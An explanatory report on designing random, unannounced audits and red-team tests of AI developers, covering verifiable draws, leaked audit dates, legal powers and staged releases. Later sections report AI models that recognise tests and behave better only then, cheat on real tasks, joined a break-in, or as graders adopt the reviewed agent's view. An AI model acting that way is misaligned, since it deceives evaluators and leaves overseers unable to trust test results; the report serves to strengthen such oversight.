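Guessing the dates helps a company very little. When an auditor draws four rounds out of 12, an average of (12 + 1)/(4 + 1) − 1 = 1.6 rounds pass before the first audit, so the 1.3 was slightly below that by chance. A company that guesses four rounds escapes altogether only if it gets all four right, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds from 12.

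The auditor can safely publish the rule, "four rounds out of 12, drawn at random", but has to keep secret which four rounds are drawn.

Even when audit dates are secret, a company can hide an exaggeration by basing its report on fewer cases. When the simulated company cut its evidence from 1,000 cases to 100, the allowance for chance grew to 9.8 points, so an exaggeration of five points passed as bad luck. The auditor never caught this company, on either fixed or random dates. Auditing every remaining round after a suspicious result did not help, because the extra audits applied the same allowance. Requiring at least 500 cases per report exposed the trick at the first audit, but this rule would also flag an honest company with few users. It also did not help against the company that knew the dates.

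An AI developer could reduce the evidence available to auditors by keeping only a small share of its agents' logs. An audit contract should therefore set a minimum for the records the developer keeps, as well as hiding the audit dates.

Two other tricks worked less well. When the company took five measurements and reported the most flattering, the auditor usually caught it in two or three rounds. Reporting figures that were two rounds old worked for about six or seven rounds.

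The simulated company has no profits to gain and no penalties to fear, so the results cannot show whether cheating would be profitable or which trick a clever company would choose. It sets its plan before the first round and keeps to it even after the auditor catches it, whereas the hake sellers in Chile changed their methods within a month. The auditor always knows the true figure, and none of the data come from real firms. The most striking result was certain in advance, since a company that tells the truth whenever somebody checks cannot fail a check. The benchmark is still a useful warning against treating "random" and "unannounced" as the same thing.

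### A draw that is secret first and provable later

When audit dates are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor drew them at random. The US tax authority once picked both James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former FBI leaders whom Donald Trump disliked, for a rare audit with odds of about 1 in 20,000 to 30,000. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* points out that this may have been a coincidence, but the process was too opaque for anyone to be sure. Chile's Comptroller General, which picks public officials for audit at random, faced accusations of political persecution for the same reason. It responded by piloting a draw that outsiders could check, according to *Why Me?*, an article on the University of Chile's random number service. An AI developer that has quarrelled with its government might well be suspicious of a surprise audit too.

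An auditor can draw a secret audit month using a sealed envelope and a die. The auditor writes down a number from 1 to 12, say 8, and gives it to a notary in the envelope. Someone then rolls a twelve-sided die in public and gets 9. The two numbers add up to 17, and subtracting 12 leaves 5, so the audit will be in May. The developer has seen the 9 but not the 8, so it can't work out the month. The auditor chose the 8 before the roll, so it couldn't steer the result. At the end of the year, the notary opens the envelope and everyone can check the sum. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a similar scheme for choosing which airport passengers to search.

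Computers can replace the notary and the die. The following steps for monthly audit draws adapt a procedure from *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project of the US standards agency NIST.

1. The auditor publishes the rule. It names the developers, the chance of an audit each month, the public source of random numbers and the exact calculation that will turn those numbers into dates.
2. For each month, the auditor picks a long secret number, the sealed seed, and publishes its fingerprint. The fingerprint, which cryptographers call a hash, is a string of characters that a standard formula produces from the number. Anyone who has the number can compute the fingerprint, but in practice nobody can work backwards to the number or find another number with the same fingerprint. Publishing it commits the auditor to the seed, as the envelope did.
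3. At a time named in the rule, after the fingerprints are out, a randomness beacon publishes a fresh number. A beacon is a public service that issues unpredictable numbers at fixed times and signs them, so that nobody can change them later. NIST's beacon issues one every minute.
4. The auditor joins the month's seed to the beacon's number and the developer's name, computes the hash of the whole, and scales it to a number between 0 and 1. If the result is below 1/12, that developer has an audit that month.
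5. When the month is over, the auditor reveals its seed. Anyone can now check the seed against the fingerprint, repeat the calculation and see whether an audit was due.

The dates must depend on both the beacon and the seed. If they depended on the beacon alone, the developer could calculate them as soon as the auditor could. For the same reason, NIST warns against using beacon values as secret keys. If the dates depended on the seed alone, the auditor could keep trying seeds until it got dates it liked.

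The seed also has to be long, so that the developer can't find it by trying every possibility. If the auditor skipped the calculation, chose a date and published the fingerprint of the date itself, the developer could compute the fingerprints of all 365 dates in the year and look for the match.

If the auditor uses a separate seed for each month, it can reveal the March seed in April without giving away the audit dates for June. The guaranteed audit in a hybrid needs one seed for the whole year, which stays sealed until the year is over. Monthly reveals also let everyone check whether a long gap between audits is due to chance or to an auditor that has stopped coming, because each seed shows whether an audit was due that month.

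The draw can also hide why an auditor came. In the airport example, officers always search passengers on a secret list and search 5% of the others at random. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* explains that cryptography can prove to a passenger that the selection was correct without revealing which of the two reasons applied. For AI developers, the secret list could contain companies that an employee has complained about. A company that received an unannounced audit would not know whether an employee had complained, which would help protect the employee.

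### Ways to cheat a provable draw

An auditor that wants to spare a friendly client could prepare five sets of seeds, publish their fingerprints in different places and later reveal only the set that produces the fewest audits. If the chance of an audit is 1 in 12 each month, a single set produces a year without an audit 35% of the time, while at least one of five sets does so 89% of the time.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, address this problem for samples of private data, where the company has a reason to cheat. They propose agreeing in advance on a name for each draw, such as "Developer A, 2027", and on several independent servers to register it. Each server accepts only one fingerprint under each name. It also records when the fingerprint arrived, so nobody can backdate one after seeing the beacon's number.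 The protection holds as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

A dishonest company could also abandon a bad draw, blame a technical fault and start again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor query every server for what it has registered, and count any draw that the company began but did not complete as a failed audit. This is harsh on a company whose server really did break down. When the auditor makes the draw, as with dates, the published rule should also cover missing seeds and illness on the team, so that these cases are settled before anyone knows which date is at stake.

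Sampling old records requires a different order of steps. The developer first publishes fingerprints of all its existing logs, and the beacon's number then picks the ones the auditor will read. No part of this draw has to be secret, because the developer can no longer change a log without changing its fingerprint. Two recent designs for checking AI work use the same order. *OVIG* (2026) samples stretches of a model's training after the company doing the training has committed to its evidence, and *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) samples jobs that volunteers' computers have already done for an AI service.

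To audit future conduct, the auditor must draw and seal the sample before the conduct occurs. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) applies this to AI models, some of which behave better when they recognise a test. The auditor seals a random list of future tasks, lets the model do its normal work and then judges the tasks on the list. The model cannot tell which tasks will be judged. The method works only if the auditor can judge a task properly afterwards and does nothing to reveal the list while the model is working.

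A random draw can't select anything that the developer left off the list. If a developer published fingerprints for only 90% of its logs, a random sample from that list would still be misleading. The auditor needs a separate way to check that the list is complete, such as comparing the number of logs with the computing power that the agents used.

### How the dates get out

Cryptography can protect a seed, but the people who carry out an audit have to know the date and could leak it. The best-documented leak involved the accounting firm KPMG. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, inspects a selection of the firm's audits each year. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 out of 50. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the firm's subsequent conduct in its order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

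In 2015, KPMG hired a PCAOB official as a partner, and he brought the list of planned inspections and the criteria for choosing them. The firm had engaged a consultant to predict the next year's selections, and he passed the criteria on to the consultant. In March 2016, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff reviewed the files for seven of them, all banks, and revised some while the firm's rules still allowed editing.

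KPMG's checks of the banks' general allowance for bad loans had been a weak point for years, but inspectors did not criticise them that year. The scheme came to light in 2017, after a partner became suspicious of a tip about a coming inspection. To replace the compromised inspections, the PCAOB then reviewed KPMG's audits of ten other banks, and found deficiencies in the checks of the allowance in six of them.

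The PCAOB chose its targets by analysis, so a consultant could try to predict them. A random draw can't be predicted, but somebody can still leak the list it produces. The table shows four ways an AI auditor's dates could leak and the trace each would leave.

| How the date gets out | What the data would show | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Travel bookings, such as a block of hotel rooms near the developer's office | The developer starts tidying up soon after the booking, and auditors who live nearby find more | Use local auditors, or book some trips that nobody takes |
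| Requests for passes, laptops or accounts | Tidying starts when the request arrives, and auditors with standing access find more | Keep passes and accounts ready all year |
| Contacts between the auditor's staff and the developer's | The systems on the list look much better than systems that a separate team draws later | Tell few people, and tell them late |
| Habits in the dates | Effort drops after each visit and rises towards the usual date, even when the auditor comes late | Draw the weekday and hour too, and never move a date for convenience |

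The comparison with a separate team's sample exposed the difference at KPMG. An auditor could make this comparison routine by having people who never see the main list draw a few extra systems each year.

Random dates also make leaks easier to detect. If a developer has had no warning, the week before an audit should look like any other week. Using logs that staff cannot alter, an auditor can count how many alerts the developer cleared and how many permissions it tightened in each of the past 52 weeks. Without a leak, the chance that the developer was busiest in the week before the visit is 1 in 52, or about 2%. The chance of this happening at two audits in a row is about 1 in 2,700. The auditor has to decide what to count before looking at the logs, since almost any week is the busiest by some measure.

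Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes add staff and admit fewer patients in response to an inspection, then reverse nearly all of these changes once it is over. A developer that tightens its agents' permissions in the week before an audit and loosens them in the week after was probably warned.

The timing of a company's preparations can show whether it is guessing the audit date or has been tipped off. A company that guesses from the calendar gradually works harder as the usual date approaches, whether or not the auditor is coming, while one with a source inside the audit team changes suddenly just before the actual date. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that nursing homes mostly respond to the general risk of inspection. But the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patients' group, has collected repeated anecdotes of homes that knew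 when inspectors were coming and brought in staff and supplies. It also describes an inspection team that arrived in the middle of a Sunday night, confirmed that staff were missing and, for the first time, cited the home for it.

Habits are the easiest of these failures to measure, because the auditor needs only its own record of audit dates. *Nursing Home Quality*, a 2003 report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, classed the timing of about a third of recent inspections as predictable. One measure GAO has used is the share of homes inspected within 15 days of the anniversary of their last inspection. If audits had a constant chance of happening each day and averaged one a year, only about 3% would fall in that window. If an AI auditor's share reached 20% over a few dozen audits, somebody would almost certainly be adjusting the dates, perhaps only to avoid holidays.

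## Carrying out unannounced audits and red-team exercises

A random audit date is useful only if the auditor can get in on that date. If a developer's lawyers delay the auditor for three days while they read the contract, the developer has had three days' notice. Both sides therefore need to agree on the auditor's right to enter, and the practical arrangements, before anyone draws a date.

### The right to arrive

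EU officials already hold part of this right. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, has had its own inspection powers since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The powers come from a new clause in the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces. Officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

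Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers in Article 14(4) of the EU's market surveillance regulation, the general law on checking products. Those powers include unannounced on-site inspections, although Article 75a itself does not mention surprise. Officials do not have to tell the company the purpose of an inspection until they conduct it. But they must inform the supervisory authority in the company's EU country beforehand, so more people could leak the date.

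These powers cover AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the general-purpose models underneath them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office could therefore inspect OpenAI over ChatGPT, but a national authority would normally deal with another company's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a note from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists some exceptions, such as systems used by courts, police forces and financial institutions.

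The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge whether the provider complies, or wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and may also talk to the provider. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a formal decision then specifies what access the provider must give and by when, so the provider knows that an evaluation is coming.

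However, the access can extend to everything the provider's employees can reach, including source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging of the evaluators' activity. If a decision opened access for six months, evaluators could work on random days within that period, and the provider might never learn which days. The rules don't mention this approach, but they don't appear to prohibit it.

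| EU provision | What it covers | Room for surprise |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 60 | High-risk systems that a company is testing in real-world conditions | Unannounced inspections, remote or on site |
| AI Act, Article 74(12) and (13) | Documents, data and source code of high-risk systems | None, because the authority has to ask for them |
| AI Act, Article 75a, with Article 14(4) of the market surveillance regulation | Systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems in very large platforms and search engines | Unannounced inspections, but officials can enter only premises in the EU |
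| AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose models | The provider knows that an evaluation is coming, but perhaps not the days or the tests |

These powers largely do not cover how a developer controls its own internal agents. The engineers who run the monitoring often work in California, where EU officials have no right of entry. The Act also excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

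It is also unclear whether the AI Office could choose a company at random. It needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but it may use its powers before opening one. In countries where officials need a judge's permission to enter a company's premises, however, the judge may ask why they suspect the company, and random selection gives them no grounds for suspicion.

In the United States, choosing AI developers at random would help an agency get warrants for unannounced audits. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to search Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho that had come up in the agency's selection process without any complaint against it. The owner refused to let him in, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. But the Court added that an agency can get one without suspecting the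 business of wrongdoing, by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A published lottery would be a good example of such a plan. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, which keeps the inspection a surprise.

Inspectors can search a business without a warrant only in industries with a long history of close regulation. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It declined to add hotels. AI development is much newer and has had little regulation, so it is unlikely to qualify soon.

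These limits bind the government, but a private auditor can come whenever the contract allows, so a contract is the quickest way to get unannounced audits in the United States. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each already let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A contract for unannounced audits would also have to specify who chooses the date and how long a delay must be to count as a refusal.

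Agreements for surprise audits should not include an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such clauses could encourage developers to take part, but a developer could then admit auditors on any day and block the report if the audit went badly.

### Preparing without giving away the date

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with this problem for decades. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement sets minimum notice periods but lets the agency carry out some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". A 1997 model protocol gave inspectors access to more places.

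| IAEA access | Notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection of most sites | One week |
| Routine inspection of most plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Extra access under the 1997 protocol | 24 hours |
| Extra access to another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |
| The halls that contain the centrifuges at certain enrichment plants | Two hours from the inspectors' request, on an unannounced visit |
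| The random share of routine inspections | None |

The agency's short-notice random inspections are the closest model for an AI audit. They began at plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, where material is always arriving and leaving. An inspector on a scheduled visit can measure only what is there that day. Under the random scheme, the operator regularly files reports of arrivals and departures in an electronic "mailbox". It can't change the reports later, and it keeps each item on site for an agreed time. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the items with the reports. Because the operator files the reports before it knows when they will be checked, a few visits can provide evidence about the whole flow of material.

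These inspections work only if the paperwork is done before the inspectors set out. States approve each inspector in advance, and under the 1997 protocol they issue visas valid for repeated entry over at least a year. They also agree beforehand on the points within a plant where inspectors may work. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them by doing so.

An AI developer could make similar arrangements. It might vet a pool of twelve auditors, any three of whom could carry out an audit, and raise objections to individuals during vetting rather than when the auditors arrive. The auditors' laptops would stay in a locked cabinet at the developer's office, and their accounts would stay active all year. The auditors should log in briefly on random days even when no audit is due, so that the developer can't infer from a login that an audit is coming.

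The developer and auditor also have to agree beforehand on what the auditor may access or change. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank provide a lockable room and read-only access to their systems, as Charnock and colleagues note. Read-only access would suit most of an AI audit. If a test needs to change something, the contract can name the systems that are off limits and the people who must approve the change.

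Security teams have good reason to want a record of everything the auditors open, since the auditors can see valuable secrets. But anyone who can read that record during the audit can tell which system the auditors will ask about next. The record could go to a security officer outside the teams under audit, who would read it during the audit only if an alarm went off.

The developer also needs someone who can let the auditors in. A named contact, with deputies on a rota that covers nights and weekends, would check their identities, find them a room and deal with problems. The contact should learn of the audit only when the notice period begins, and should tell other staff only when the auditors agree.

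Two hours is a sensible maximum for that notice, because a developer can quickly clear alerts or tighten permissions. Auditors with standing accounts can remove nearly all of that risk by copying the alert queue and the list of permissions before they phone the contact. Once they have the records, they can give staff a day or more to prepare for a long interview or a demonstration.

EU law already contains a limited version of this freeze. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what caused the incident, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

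### What the first two assessments needed

METR visited Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation in 2026, and the visits give an idea of the staff and access an audit needs. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the one evaluator there substantial access to internal systems and that its staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout. He wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and only some of his METR colleagues could read a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

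Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and were on the premises that evening. This suggests that access need not take weeks when a company wants the investigators there. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data.

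| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One | Three |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring and security of internal agents | Agents' behaviour during one incident |
| Access | Internal systems, information and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and nine researchers |
| Main limits | Published findings do not cover how staff review and escalate alerts | The evaluators could not query the main model involved or reach OpenAI's infrastructure data directly |

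Each assessment took roughly 15 to 18 person-days on site, plus the writing. One audit a year on that scale at each of six developers would need only about 100 person-days on site. It would be harder to have three qualified people available on a date that nobody knows in advance. Computing is also expensive. The OpenAI assessment used about $400,000 of AI services to read the transcripts. OpenAI provided these services free, but METR took no payment for the work.

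OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period to examine and proposed one of the seven questions, and the two sides agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had been effective. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms, though METR stated that no unexplained redaction was important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions in drafting the report. An unannounced auditor with a guaranteed right to return would face less of this pressure.

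The investigators also used a random draw to test whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, they received a much broader set. They then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages, but that they had only a little over 90% of the activity because parts of the transcripts were missing.

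Any auditor can copy this method. If a developer keeps two records of the same activity, such as computing bills and agent logs, the auditor can draw entries from one and look for them in the other. A developer that wants to hide an activity then has to alter both records.

### Drawing what the auditors examine

Auditors who are permanently on site can still surprise the developer by choosing at random which systems to inspect. This works best if they select each system only after finishing the previous one. If they announce all six of the week's systems on Monday, the team that runs the sixth has until Friday to prepare.

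Auditors should also fetch the material themselves. If they have to go through staff, they can ask for the logs of 20 systems and read only four, so that anyone who wanted to hide something would have to doctor all 20. They can also pick a random day from the past year and examine what happened then. The developer couldn't have known at the time which day would be picked, so this works even if everyone knows the auditors are coming, provided that staff can't alter the logs.

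Auditors need to choose a sampling method that suits the material, because a simple random draw can miss rare cases. Suppose a developer's agents carried out 10,000 runs last month, 200 of them with administrator permissions. A simple random draw of 100 runs would include two of these on average, but would include none 13% of the time. An auditor could instead draw 50 runs from the 200 and 50 from the rest, then correct for the uneven draw when estimating the overall failure rate.

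The developer's incident log contains only events that somebody recognised as incidents, so an auditor sampling incidents should also draw from alerts that staff dismissed as harmless and from activity that never set off an alert. Charnock and colleagues suggest checking whether staff reviewed alerts quickly enough to prevent harm. For this, the auditor needs to know when each step happened as well as the final decision.

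Outside auditors should also randomly sample the practice tasks, or environments, used in training, because developers' own reviews miss some bad ones. Anthropic reviews its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, but Charnock and colleagues report that some problematic environments still got through and that the company has not measured how well the review works. The sample should therefore include environments that passed the review, to show how many problematic ones it misses.

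Interviews also work better when auditors choose people at random. If they pick five people each month from the same group of 40, including those already interviewed, each person has about an 80% chance of at least one interview in a year. An employee who wants to report a problem can wait for a routine invitation. Managers can't easily coach the whole group, and can't tell whether a complaint led to the interview. Auditors should hold all five interviews on the same day, before the first person can tell the others what came up.

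### Testing the live service from ordinary accounts

Some red-teaming can be done without a visit. A tester can open an ordinary customer account and check at random times whether the safeguards still work. Such tests can catch a filter that failed during maintenance or reveal that the developer changed the model or its instructions without saying so.

Ordinary accounts matter because evaluators often receive different ones. At OpenAI, METR's investigators needed a version of the model without its cybersecurity filters to read transcripts about hacking. An account with that access can't show whether the filters protect the public. Testers should therefore use an ordinary means of payment and send plenty of harmless requests as well.

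The best timetable for tests depends on whether lapses are accidental or deliberate. Suppose a filter fails for five hours and the tester can run four short tests a day. The table shows the chance that at least one test falls within those five hours, assuming that any such test would detect the failure. In the last column, someone who knows the rule for scheduling the tests, but not the randomly drawn times, chooses the five hours to avoid them.

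| Timetable | Accidental failure | Failure timed to avoid the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every six hours exactly | 83% | 0% |
| One random moment in each six-hour block | 74% | 66% |
| Four random moments in each day | 60% | 59% |

Evenly spaced tests are best at catching accidents, because random tests sometimes bunch together. But evenly spaced tests are useless against a developer that, for example, switches to a filter that uses less computing power between tests. Running one test at a random point in each block of time is almost as good at catching accidents and removes most of this weakness.

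A silent update is harder to recognise than a broken filter, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. The tester has to ask a fixed set of questions many times before and after a suspected change. The tester should also keep some questions secret and add some new ones each time, or the developer could tune the model to the set.

In the EU, officials appear to have the power to run such tests. The market surveillance regulation lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets them do so remotely. For a chatbot, that would presumably mean opening an account under another name.

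Private testers need permission, because most developers' terms forbid attempts to get round safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour, a promise in the contract that the developer will not take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. It should also cover suspended accounts. If the developer closes a tester's account for suspicious behaviour, the tester should record that the misuse detection worked and open another account. A lawyer or other third party can keep a sealed list of the testers' accounts, so that the developer can confirm who the testers were after the tests but not during them.

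Testers should also limit what they ask for, since they can usually use requests with harmless answers to establish that a filter has failed. If a model starts to give real help with a weapon, the tester should stop, keep the answer off ordinary computers and report it straight away, even though this reveals the test.

### Exercises that the response team does not expect

Tests from ordinary accounts show whether a safeguard blocks a request, but not whether anyone at the developer would notice an attack and stop it. To test this, a red team has to stage an attack without warning the people on duty. METR's published findings from its work at Anthropic leave out what happens after a monitor raises an alert, which is what such an exercise would test.

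European financial firms have undergone unannounced red-team tests for years, and the European Central Bank published a framework for them, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms that regulators select must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists study who might attack the firm and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the defenders do not. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the test together.

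The test surprises only the defenders. The firm's management knows about it months ahead and helps define its scope, so a bank that wanted to look good could quietly strengthen its defences first. An AI regulator could copy the division between the control team and the defenders, but pick a random start date and tell the control team only shortly beforehand. Testing AI developers once every three years would be far too rare, although each exercise could be much shorter. A red team might spend two days imitating an agent that tries to copy planted, worthless files it has no reason to touch.

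The control team at an AI developer could consist of the named contact, a senior security manager and a lawyer. It should not include the head of the response team. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts it causes. This is sensible in an ordinary audit, but when the test is unannounced, only the control team should be able to see the labels.

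An unannounced test can go badly if someone who needs to know about it isn't told. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings. Two testers entered a county courthouse at night and set off the alarm. They showed the police a letter of authorisation, but the county sheriff, who had not known about the test, said the state had no authority to permit a break-in at a county building and arrested them. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the county might be the cloud company that owns the computers it uses, or a customer whose data the agents handle. The developer needs their written permission before the test begins.

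The team also needs rules for stopping. It should end or pause the exercise if

- a real incident begins, or nobody can quickly tell whether an event is part of the test,
- the exercise reaches customers' data or any system outside the agreed scope,
- staff are about to take a step that would harm users, such as shutting down a hospital's access to the model, or
- an AI agent taking part does something outside the plan.

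A member of the control team must be on call throughout the exercise to confirm within minutes whether an alarm is part of it. Staff who suspect a test should still respond as if the attack were real, because they will eventually face a real one. For the same reason, the control team member should confirm that it is a test only after staff have raised the alarm with the right person.

Either side should be able to stop the exercise for safety, but a developer could abuse this right to halt a test that it is failing. Each stop therefore needs a written reason, which the report should include. The European rules offer a good alternative to abandoning the test. If the attackers can't safely continue in secret, the control team can, with the supervisor's approval, let attackers and defenders work together for the rest of the test. The results should show how long it took for someone to notice,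 for the right person to find out and for the agent to stop. These times are more useful than a single pass or fail, and the next exercise can show whether they have improved.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods are much better at surprising people than at surprising a model. An agent starting a task usually has no information about the audit, so keeping the date secret makes no difference to it. It may still behave better than usual if the task looks like a test, whatever the date.

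Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same thing with simple software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Inspecting the cars on a random day would not have helped, because the laboratory conditions were the same every day. Researchers found the problem by measuring emissions as the cars drove on ordinary roads.

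AI models can become better at recognising tests without anyone intending it. Charnock and colleagues cite 2026 research on the training of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. During one stage of training meant to improve o3's abilities, the rate at which it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. The model may have recognised tests more often than this, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. However, mentioning a test does not prove that the model behaved differently because of it.

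They also describe an Anthropic experiment with a model that strongly sought rewards. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, yet the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. The model may have recognised the tests, or the tests may not have covered the relevant behaviour. Either way, the clean result on those tests was poor evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

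An agent that recognises tests can badly distort an audit's result. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of the tasks it believes are real, never cheats when it recognises a test, and recognises 80% of tests. The auditor will measure a cheating rate of 20% × 10% = 2%, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests would make the auditor more confident in the 2% figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

An auditor can instead sample real use. An auditor who draws 1,000 tasks from the agents' ordinary work and examines how the agents did them will find cheating in about 100, since the model had no test to recognise. An agent might suspect a test during real work too, but the sample would still show how it behaves there. deVadoss's method of sealing a random list of future tasks works this way. The auditor can also compare the cheating rate in real use with the rate on tests of similar difficulty.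 A large gap would suggest that the model can tell tests from real use.

Internal use is the best place to start, because the developer owns the work and can tell its employees that auditors may read it. Sampling the public's conversations raises harder privacy questions. Charnock and colleagues describe an approach in which AI graders read large numbers of transcripts to estimate overall rates and people examine only a small sample. This limits how many conversations people see, but it depends on how reliable the graders are. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in, to read transcripts at OpenAI, the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The sample that people read should therefore include randomly chosen tasks that the graders passed, as well as tasks they flagged.

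Sampling real use reveals only what the model has already had a chance to do. If one task in a million offers an opportunity to help build a weapon, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. Red teams therefore have to create such situations rather than wait for them to occur. They can make these tests harder for the model to recognise by taking a real task from the logs and changing one detail, such as adding a password that the agent has no permission to use.

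## Randomising a staged release

Red teams can invent difficult situations for a model, but they cannot anticipate everything that millions of people will do with it, so some failures appear only after release. Releasing the model in stages gives the developer a chance to respond before most people encounter these failures. If the developer also chooses the users for each stage at random, it can fairly compare people who have the model with those who are still waiting.

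Technology companies already release ordinary software this way. According to *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023), they typically give an update to a small, randomly chosen share of users, then widen the share until everyone has the update or the company abandons it. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers spread a release over seven days. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that field tests of AI systems could similarly start small and gradually expand, as drug trials do.

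In an early staged release in 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2, a model that writes text, in four sizes over about nine months. It started with the smallest because it was worried about misuse. This gave researchers time to study the smaller versions before the largest came out. But anyone could download each size as soon as it appeared, so there was no group without access to compare against, and OpenAI could not have taken any version back.

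### Running the lottery

Suppose a developer with 100 million users wants to replace its model with a new one. It could randomly assign the new model to individual users, whole organisations or whole regions. Randomising by individual gives the most precise comparison, because there are so many of them. But colleagues share prompts and answers, so if half an office has the new model, the other half will be partly affected too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing units that match how effects spread. In this case, the developer should randomise by organisation.

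Randomising larger units makes the comparison less precise, because people in the same organisation resemble each other. If organisations have 50 users each and the correlation between two colleagues' outcomes is 0.02, the developer needs 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as many users as it would by randomising individuals. Randomising by region can capture effects on people who do not use the model, but there are few regions to randomise. For example, four countries can receive a model one after another in only 24 orders.

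The developer then fixes the list of eligible accounts and draws their order at random. The first wave might contain 1% of users, the second 9% and the third 40%. A sealed seed and a public randomness beacon, as in the draw for audit dates, would let outsiders check that the developer did not move friendly customers to the front. If free and paying users behave very differently, the developer should draw from each group separately, so that every wave contains the usual mix of both.

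After the last wave, 1% of users (a million people) might keep the old model for another three months. This holdout group would provide a comparison for effects that build up slowly. Kelly and colleagues warn that some harms, such as loss of skills, may emerge only after sustained use or when people lose access to the AI.

They also want researchers to name a single main outcome before the trial starts and to record harms in the same way in both groups. If a developer looks at 20 independent outcomes that the new model does not affect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5% level just by chance. Whoever grades the conversations should not know which model wrote the replies.

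The new model must also stay the same during the trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of AI's effect on people. One expert was planning a study when the chosen model began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. A developer that runs its own trial can postpone updates or treat each major update as a new release.

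Stopping rules should specify how many incidents will pause the release, who decides and how quickly. Each check of the data adds another chance of a false alarm, so a developer that tests at the 5% level at five equally spaced checks has about a 14% chance of at least one. Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects. That is sensible for a scientific claim but too strict for a pause, because a false alarm only delays the release by a few days, while missing a harm may be far worse. A developer can pause on weak evidence and still require strong evidence before announcing that a model is harmful or safe.

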